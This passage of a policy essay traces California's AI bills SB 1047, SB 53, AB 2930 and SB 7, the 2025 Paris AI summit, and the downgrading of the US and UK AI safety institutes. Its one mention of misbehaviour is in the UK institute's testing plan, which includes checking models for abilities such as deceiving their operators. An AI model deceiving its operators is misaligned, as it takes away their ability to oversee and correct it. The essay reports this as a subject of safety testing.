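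A duty to prevent misuse posed a more specific problem for open-source developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't control what others do with them, so such a duty might persuade it not to publish at all. Mozilla (2024), writing with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, objected to the bill "as currently written" but supported its aim of responsible development. Wiener amended the shutdown rule so that it did not cover copies outside the developer's control. But developers remained responsible for what others might do with a published model, so the objection still had some force.

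### The supporters, and Anthropic in between

In a July letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with large changes, above all a move away from enforcement before any harm had happened. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. By the time the bill passed, he had also removed a proposed new regulator and the penalty of perjury for false safety statements, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute, which quoted the letter in 2025, was unimpressed by the company's hesitation.

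The bill's support was broader than its sponsors' origins would suggest. Bengio, Hinton and Elon Musk endorsed it, as did more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state's federation of labour unions and the National Organization for Women. Many of these supporters were not thinking about bioweapons. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, said that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and supported the bill because they disliked AI. Ball opposed the bill, but his claim is plausible, because a union that expects AI to copy its members' voices has reasons to want some legal restraint on AI companies.

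Supporters also used the accelerationists' own words against them. An opinion article in CalMatters (2024) attacked the "effective accelerationist" wing of Silicon Valley for its hostility to sustainability, social responsibility and ethics, all of which Andreessen had listed among his enemies the year before. This criticism could also reach readers who cared little about extinction, because it was about who opposed the bill.

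The legislature passed the bill in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

### Ethics critics were divided, and the best known were mostly quiet

The people who had argued most fiercely about existential risk in 2023 played little part in the debate over the bill. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2024 lists about forty supporters, most of them safety groups and small technology firms, and nine opponents, all business associations. Neither list includes Gebru's DAIR, the AI Now Institute or Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru, Bender and Whittaker did not become prominent voices for or against the bill that summer either.

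This silence is not evidence of opposition. These are small organisations, and the bill did nothing about the harms they study. They may also have been reluctant to side with either the people behind the extinction statement, who supported the bill, or Andreessen, who opposed it. Whatever the reason, few of the field's best-known researchers told Newsom that the bill was worth having even though it was not their own.

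Others who shared some of their views did take sides. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype who also worries about loss of control, backed the bill but warned in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that it would not be "nearly enough". Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of the large platforms, ran a petition for the bill. Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had thought that most claims about AI's disruptive power were hype and that problems "in the here and now" should come first. He changed his mind after using the systems, and his magazine published an article in favour of the bill. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* stated that its signatories did not agree about which risks were most concerning.

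Mozilla was the clearest case of a digital-rights organisation that opposed the bill. It had long campaigned for privacy and accountable AI, but in this case it gave more weight to open source. Hugging Face signed the same letter as Mozilla. It employed Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethics team with Gebru, but the letter is poor evidence of her own opinion.

Influence also came from Congress. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Her complaint resembled those of the ethics critics. She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from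 advanced models, citing a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, studies failures in AI systems used to judge people. He and his colleague Arvind Narayanan had also argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy.

Lofgren claimed more than the paper did. Kapoor and his co-authors had found too little research to tell how much danger open models add to what people can already do with other tools. That was reason to doubt claims that the models added much danger as well as claims that they added little, and it was a judgement about the models of early 2024. The phrase nevertheless kept circulating, and by autumn the accelerationist newsletter From the New World was celebrating, in *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, that "even Nancy Pelosi" had cited a letter containing it. The newsletter's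 author despised progressive advocacy groups about as much as safety advocates.

Kapoor and his colleagues had not sought this, but it is a small, documented example of how research that questions catastrophic risk can help people who want no rules at all.

### What Newsom objected to

Newsom began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made several objections that are hard to reconcile.

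Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The first objection implies a wider law and the second a narrower one, but both make sense if regulators should consider how a system is used and ignore its size. Ethics critics and accelerationists had each argued for that approach, for opposite purposes.

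Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody really wanted SB 1047 rejected for leaving out small models. That was true of the two sides that fought over the bill, but ethics critics, including Gebru and her co-signatories in the EU debate, had long wanted rules for simple software too.

Newsom's argument does not address the bill's purpose. Rules on how hospitals or employers use AI do nothing about a person who wants help with a biological weapon, because that person will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. The developer may be the only party both able to prevent the harm and willing to obey the law. Newsom himself wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve".

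### Did the argument come from the ethics critics?

The ethics critics' favourite contrast, between hypothetical and demonstrable risks, very likely reached Governor Newsom through members of Congress. Newsom wrote that the federal safety institute was developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used exactly those words in her letter to Wiener three weeks before the bill passed. The match could be chance, but this is hardly a stock phrase. Lofgren had also written to Newsom that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and eight California Democrats in Congress urged a veto.

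The sentence about high-risk environments is not in Lofgren's letter to Wiener, and it has other possible origins. Among ethics critics, the closest match is a March 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on where it is used. But Midha had asked for rules on high-risk applications in June. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, wrote in TIME that legislators should regulate applications and leave the general-purpose technology alone. He had told the US Senate much the same before there was a bill. In a letter reproduced in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of technology and free-market groups reduced the case against the bill to one complaint, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

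The governor's staff could have taken the term "high-risk" from existing law rather than from any of these people. A 2023 California law already required the state to list every "high-risk" automated decision system its agencies used, and the EU had built its AI Act around the term.

Newsom listed the current risks on which the legislature had sent him better bills: threats to democracy, misinformation and deepfakes, privacy, critical infrastructure, and workforce disruption. His omission of discrimination is more telling, since Lofgren had mentioned it twice and no subject matters more to ethics critics. He also didn't turn to those critics for help. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and vocal opponent of the bill, to lead a group that would propose new safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

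Newsom had also worried about the effect on business before he issued the veto message. Earlier in September he told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. He seems most likely to have decided on economic grounds and then used a respectable argument that several camps had already made. The ethics critics supplied part of its wording, but there is no sign that they persuaded him.

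### Did those who wanted to regulate uses support bills that did?

Anyone who seriously believed the argument about real-world use could support AB 2930, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was promoting in the same session. The bill covered automated tools that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. It required both the developer and the user of such a tool to assess its effects every year and give the assessment to the state's civil rights agency on request. People would be told about the tool before or when it was used to make a decision about them.

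AB 2930 was an almost exact example of regulating uses in high-risk settings. In her letter, Lofgren criticized SB 1047 for neglecting discrimination but did not mention AB 2930, a bill on discrimination before the same legislature. She wrote that she rarely commented on state legislation, which may explain the omission but also shows that she thought SB 1047 worth an exception. There is no sign that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for AB 2930, although Midha had called for rules on high-risk applications. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed both bills. Late amendments limited AB 2930 to employment, and the session ended on 31 August without a final Senate vote, so the bill never reached Newsom.

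Newsom did sign other bills that month regulating uses of AI, which counts in his favour. One stops health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm's judgement. Consumer Watchdog thought he had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world" on the larger questions, but acknowledged that he had signed bills on training data and political advertising.

The following year gave him two clearer tests.

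| Bill | What it regulated | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties and liability for developers of the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Automated decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Lapsed in the Senate |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety disclosure by developers of the largest models | Newsom signed it |
| SB 7 (2025) | Employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers | Newsom vetoed it |

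Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed a report from Li's group that recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Developers of the largest models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The bill drops SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a dangerous model, but keeps CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the two parts Lofgren had said she liked. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047.

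Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it takes no more account than SB 1047 did of whether anyone deploys the model in a high-risk setting. If he had vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by size, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53's weaker obligations explain his change of mind much better.

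Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which Senator Jerry McNerney had written with the backing of the state's labour federation. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make employment decisions, and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Few bills could fit Newsom's own description more closely, since dismissal is a critical decision and the systems use workers' personal data.

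Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, which regulated uses of AI, on 13 October. He wrote that he shared the concern, but that the notice rules would apply to businesses using quite harmless tools and the state should first see how its privacy agency's new regulations worked. That spring he had cautioned the agency against going too far. His objection was nearly the same as the one he made in 2024 to SB 1047, a bill about models, which he said would burden "even the most basic functions".

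## The Paris summit of February 2025: extinction risk left the agenda, and binding rules did not replace it

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It continued the series of AI summits that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. Governments turned from extinction risk to work, the environment and AI in the public interest. Ethics critics had wanted all these subjects on the programme, but the summit produced no binding rule on any of them.

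### A programme that ethics critics had partly asked for

Just before the Bletchley summit of 2023, more than 100 organisations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) reports their complaint that a few large companies dominated a closed event and that the organisers had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, quotes the letter's objection to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Kate Bell of Britain's Trades Union Congress pointed out that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired.

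The French organisers met several of these complaints. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France admitted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The French summit's five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* listed greener AI as one of the summit's three objectives.

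According to techUK's *AI Action Summit*, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told delegates at the opening that they needed to move from science fiction to real-world applications. She had earlier said there was no evidence that AI might escape human control. Ethics critics and accelerationists had both used the science-fiction line before, but in Paris a host government seeking investors was using it. The groups that wrote to Sunak had not asked for investment, but Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a programme meant to raise €200 billion across Europe.

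It is hard to say how much the critics' complaints influenced the French. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France was planning the summit, and questioning the EU's proposed rules on liability for AI, well before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In 2023 it had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding duties on large models. With Mistral as a national champion, the French government had its own reasons to prefer a summit about opportunity. Bouverot said the organisers had followed, not caused, a change in the global conversation. Ethics critics had certainly worked for that change, as had many companies.

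### Where safety went, and what took its place

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a safety researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk. Researchers and companies presented security threats and safety plans in hotels around the city. Delegates met in a back room to discuss the new International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts had written under Yoshua Bengio's leadership.

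The governments also let a specific commitment lapse. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they had agreed to identify the level at which risks from advanced models would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January, and reported that it contained no such thresholds and no plan to develop them. The draft did praise the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments that companies had made there.

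Ó hÉigeartaigh also found that discussion of current harms, "requiring no flights of fancy", was muted. Ethics critics had argued for two years that talk of extinction was crowding out talk of present harms. If that were the main obstacle, present harms should have received more attention once extinction risk left the agenda. Instead, most of the time and money in Paris went to investment and national competition. One summit is limited evidence, and the French had chosen their priorities for other reasons, but the result is consistent with the two studies Häggström had found.

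### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on the second day. He told delegates he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference. He made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI would remain the world's standard; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship; and the administration would pursue growth that favoured workers, because AI would never replace human beings.

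Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. Andreessen had made the same argument about competition in 2023, and Vance promised the same remedy, few rules and a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else.

He attacked two laws by name: the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law. Neither is an AI law or has anything to do with extinction, and digital-rights groups value both. He had a point about small firms, for which the fixed costs of complying with privacy law are a heavier burden than for Google. But the speech offered nothing to someone who rejected existential-risk framing and wanted strict rules on present harms. Kraus suggests this was because some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing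 social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". These politicians evidently gave little weight to the distinction that ethics critics had spent years drawing between their work and safety.

Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." (quoted in the editor's introduction to Nelson's *Three Fallacies*, 2025, another speech from the summit). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

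Vance left without hearing von der Leyen's speech, though he would have agreed with some of it. "We have to cut red tape – and we will," she told the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, but said in his closing address that AI needed regulation if people were to trust it, DW reported. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to list the laws standing in the way of progress. In many areas, she said, no such laws exist, or the ones that do are too weak.

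### A statement in the ethics critics' language

The summit's official text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In it, participants say they have launched "concrete actions to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". Their priorities included wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, benefits for work, sustainability, and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The leaked draft also mentioned human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. An ethics critic could have written most of the statement, apart from the word "safe" and some polite references to the earlier summits.

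CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, as signatories to the Paris declaration, compared with 29 for Bletchley's and 11 for Seoul's. Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to most of the leading Western AI labs, did not sign.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported its objections that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect the government's position on those two subjects, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House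 of Lords that July, repeated the official reasons almost word for word and noted that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. His remark is compatible with the official explanation, which mostly concerned omissions, but omissions are an odd reason to refuse to sign when signing had no downside.

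The US declined to explain its refusal to sign, but CSIS reported that the US disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that many observers had thought the words about inclusion guaranteed an American refusal, since the Trump administration was campaigning against diversity programmes. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

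Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the US had set conditions barring the statement from mentioning existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, France met only the first condition, which the January draft had already met. The statement still mentioned the environment, and the US did not sign it. Dropping extinction risk therefore did not make the rest of the text acceptable to the Americans. If anything, they objected most to the ethics vocabulary.

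### What rights groups obtained

On the summit's first day, Amnesty International's *GLOBAL/FRANCE* (2025) asked for "binding and enforceable regulation" and warned governments not to let corporate interests sway them. Amnesty's French branch and other groups made the same demand in European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, writing that "true progress lies in binding frameworks". Rights groups did get several new institutions, one of them with substantial funding.

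| What critics wanted | What Paris produced | Binding duty on companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternatives to the large firms | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | None |
| Limits on AI's environmental cost | A Coalition for Sustainable AI and an observatory on energy use | None |
| Protection for workers | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | None |
| Less market concentration | A stated priority in the declaration | None |
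| Enforceable human-rights safeguards | General references to human rights | None |

The summit's most substantial result was Current AI, a foundation whose backers include philanthropies, companies such as Google and Salesforce, and ten governments, among them France, Germany, India, Kenya and Chile. It is supposed to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* welcomed the foundation and asked it to fund groups that work with marginalised people. Nyalleng Moorosi of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, was more guarded in an interview with Computer Weekly. She wanted a definition of "public interest" strict enough to keep companies from capturing the project, and pointed out that even "public AI" may run on computers rented from the same private firms.

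The environmental coalition had a colder reception. Access Now said that a non-binding body without financial commitments was weak from the outset. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, AlgorithmWatch's directors, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), were pleased that the sustainability of AI itself had entered international politics, but wrote that their organisation does not generally take part in "window-dressing activities". AlgorithmWatch had instead joined more than 100 civil-society groups in a separate campaign.

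Mozilla was happier with the summit than most. Its vice-president Linda Griffin told Computer Weekly that earlier summits had treated open-source AI only as a risk and that Paris had changed the conversation. This was a gain for Mozilla, which had opposed SB 1047 over open source, though Griffin also urged scepticism towards "claims against regulation".

Rights groups almost immediately lost something more concrete than anything they had gained. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that the European Commission had withdrawn its proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, and that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

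### "Missed opportunity", for different reasons

Nearly everyone who wanted rules called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Access Now and AlgorithmWatch used the phrase in their headlines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it too. The 100 organisations had used the same phrase about Bletchley.

Despite the larger guest list, rights groups objected that the summit neglected people whom AI already harms. In *AI Summit* (2025), ARTICLE 19 complained of "lip service to human rights" and observed that the summit had paid much more attention to companies than to welfare offices, border agencies and police forces, where some of the most serious risks arise. EDRi regretted that the organisers had put "business and industry needs over public interest". Access Now judged the outcome weaker than what states had already accepted in UN resolutions, and said that few civil-society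 organisations had been invited, especially from poorer countries. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group, added in *AI Action Summit* that Latin America was largely absent.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute attended the Paris summit as delegates. In their statement, they supported the French plan for public-interest AI but thought the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" would overwhelm it. They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all. Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, spoke on a summit panel. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she called the summit's themes "progress in the right direction", but wrote that silence about corporate power, surveillance and military AI took everyone "two steps backwards".

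None of these groups asked for extinction risk to come back. In The Wire's *Paris Summit Showed That Policy Makers Ignore How AI is Harming People*, Amnesty's senior director of research and policy condemned both agendas. On this account, industry had pushed "existential doomsday narratives" at the first two summits and states had pushed national AI industries at the third, and both times powerful people had avoided talking about human rights. This position is consistent, and it leaves no reason to regret the change because it treats the old agenda as no better than the new one. But it overlooks that the earlier summits had at least obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, while the Paris summit mainly tidied up those commitments.

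Some people on the ethics side spoke more favourably of safety. ARTICLE 19 wrote that prioritising "AI safety, grounded in human rights, is a must". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that like-minded countries should find other forums to continue "building the safety agenda". Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke at Macron's dinner the night before Vance's speech, with Vance in the room. She called the supposed trade-offs between safety and progress, and between rights and innovation, false choices. All three treated safety and rights as complementary causes with a common opponent, which few ethics critics had done in the summer of 2023.

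Safety advocates were angrier, because they had lost a process they regarded as theirs. Max Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the declaration was a "step backwards", and his Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI had called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, took a similar view from a fundamental-rights perspective, telling Davies that the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

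The two camps' remedies overlapped only partly. Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which would be a binding rule. But his first demand was that democracies keep their lead in AI, and Kak and Myers West thought the race for that lead was the problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against putting extreme risks, inclusion and social harms back into one summit, because he feared quarrels and watered-down results. He also argued that narrow rules on the most advanced models threatened American policy less than broad regulation "across society". His approach may well be good tactics for safety advocates, but it is unwelcome to ethics critics because most of what they want is the broad regulation he would leave to other forums.

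### What each side wanted from Delhi

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The word "safety" was already missing from the Paris summit's title, and the new title left out "action" too. After Paris, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

Those who still believed in the summit series wanted incompatible things from it. Amodei wanted security risks, economic disruption and the democracies' lead in AI to top the agenda. Griffin hoped India, the next host, would widen participation further and speak for countries outside the American and Chinese blocs. Amnesty's director expected little progress on rights, given India's own record. Amnesty had documented mass facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in the state of Telangana that kept eligible people from receiving welfare. The director made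 this forecast eleven months before the summit, and a government's conduct at home is an imperfect guide to what it will accept as a host.

The American position had hardened well before Delhi. Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued in June 2025. A month later the White House complained in an action plan that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation. It also recommended deleting misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on AI risk. Ethics critics had fought to put all three subjects into such documents.

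## What became of the US and UK safety institutes, and whether ethics critics helped to weaken them

Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias. President Trump had already repealed the order behind the American institute, and in June 2025 his administration removed "safety" from its name too. There is little evidence that ethics critics helped to weaken the institutes, although they had ridiculed the fears that led both governments to set them up. Their main complaints were that the institutes were too narrow and had no power, and the officials who changed the institutes had other reasons.

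### Tests that companies could refuse

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Companies would share information voluntarily.

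The institute planned to test for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and for harm to society, including biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". Its staff would also try to break models' safeguards and look for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators. The plan therefore included the ethics critics' main subject from the start, and ministers intended to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others. The foreword struck a different tone, quoting the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

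The American institute grew out of President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

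Neither institute could demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the American institute in law, but Congress never passed it, so a later administration could change the institute's name and purpose without asking Congress. By late 2025 seven other countries, including the US, had set up similar institutes, but Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls Britain's the only well-resourced one.

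### What ethics critics wanted the institutes to become

Britain's voluntary system was in trouble within six months. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the institute early access to their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not provided this access for their latest models. Even when a company cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and study its answers. They could not inspect the training data.

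The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted how much such tests could prove. A company can train its model on the test questions, or later change the product in a way that undoes the safeguards the testers saw. More fundamentally, a language model may end up in a homework app or a welfare office, whereas people who test a drug or a car engine know roughly how customers will use it. The methods of the time were especially poor at measuring effects on minorities. An opponent of testing could have used the headline of ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, but the article also quoted Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, who said policymakers were "right to see a role for evaluation methods".

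The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making the safety institute much stronger. It wanted Parliament to give the safety institute and other regulators a legal right to inspect models, training data and documentation, including information on energy use and labour practices. They would also be able to block products that appeared too unsafe, such as the voice-cloning systems that fraudsters were already using. Testers would work with the regulators of particular sectors and study AI where people actually use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute based its proposal on medicine, where a regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, and warned that such systems typically cost more than £100 million a year. Even SB 1047 would not have gone this far, since it left developers to decide whether their own models were fit to release.

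American criticism concentrated on the quality of safety research. In December 2023 the leaders of the House science committee, the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about the research it planned to fund through the new institute. *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, a summary by COSSA, an association of social-science organisations, lists their complaints as self-referential findings, a lack of rigorous critique, and disagreement over basic definitions. A WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom reported that some experts with years of experience probing AI systems shared these concerns.

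Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology, then cited the letter in its advice to NIST, *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), and agreed that existing safety methods "lack scientific validity". This is the clearest case of an ethics organisation casting doubt on the institute's science in an official setting. But Data & Society also asked the agency to do more work, by developing sound methods that also protect rights.

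Serena Oduro of Data & Society had by then seen the institute's remit begin to narrow. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she recalls the first workshop NIST held for the institute, in November 2023, where the organisers proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". She asked that all the groups consider bias and discrimination, because these affect every kind of testing. NIST did not act on her request, and the society group became one on "Safety & Security". This is one participant's account, but it describes events under Biden, more than a year before the deregulatory turn. If ethics critics could not keep a working group under a fairly sympathetic administration, they probably had little influence over a hostile one.

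### January to July 2025

Biden's order covered civil rights and privacy as well as national security, as TIME reported when Republicans promised to scrap it. It required developers of the most powerful models to test them and share the results with the government. It also led to protections unrelated to catastrophic risk. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), these included guidance for federal agencies on using AI in high-risk matters such as welfare benefits, and a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

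In December 2023, soon after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Republican platform of July 2024, quoted by Fortune (2024), said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. In the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind those that hindered American dominance in AI. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, one of which contained the guidance on welfare systems. Under the new order, AI had to be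 free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) added that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". Developers' duty to report their tests ended and the rights guidance came up for revision in the same week, but the institute survived.

Britain changed its institute on 14 February. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, said its work "won't change", but his department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start, which suggests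 that it had done little work on discrimination, despite what its founding paper promised.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as a "Fairness Innovation Challenge" to support technical and social remedies. This division of labour is partly defensible, since the Ada Lovelace Institute itself had argued that a model's effects depend on where people use it. But it had wanted the safety institute to work with regulators who know those settings, and a scheme that funds remedies does not test the most widely used models. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, was "deeply concerned", according to LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Khlaaf (2025), of the AI Now Institute, warned against superficial checks on military AI.

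The American institute seemed close to collapse in February. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure early in the month, and two weeks later news organisations reported that NIST would dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts could destroy the institute because they were aimed at people still on probation, usually in their first year, and most of the institute's staff were that new. By March NIST had lost dozens of employees, far fewer than the reports had predicted.

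In March NIST also rewrote its agreement for outside scientists who worked with the institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a reprint of a WIRED report, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists. The deletions covered both safety and ethics, whose researchers had spent two years insisting that their fields were different. NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin, and asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

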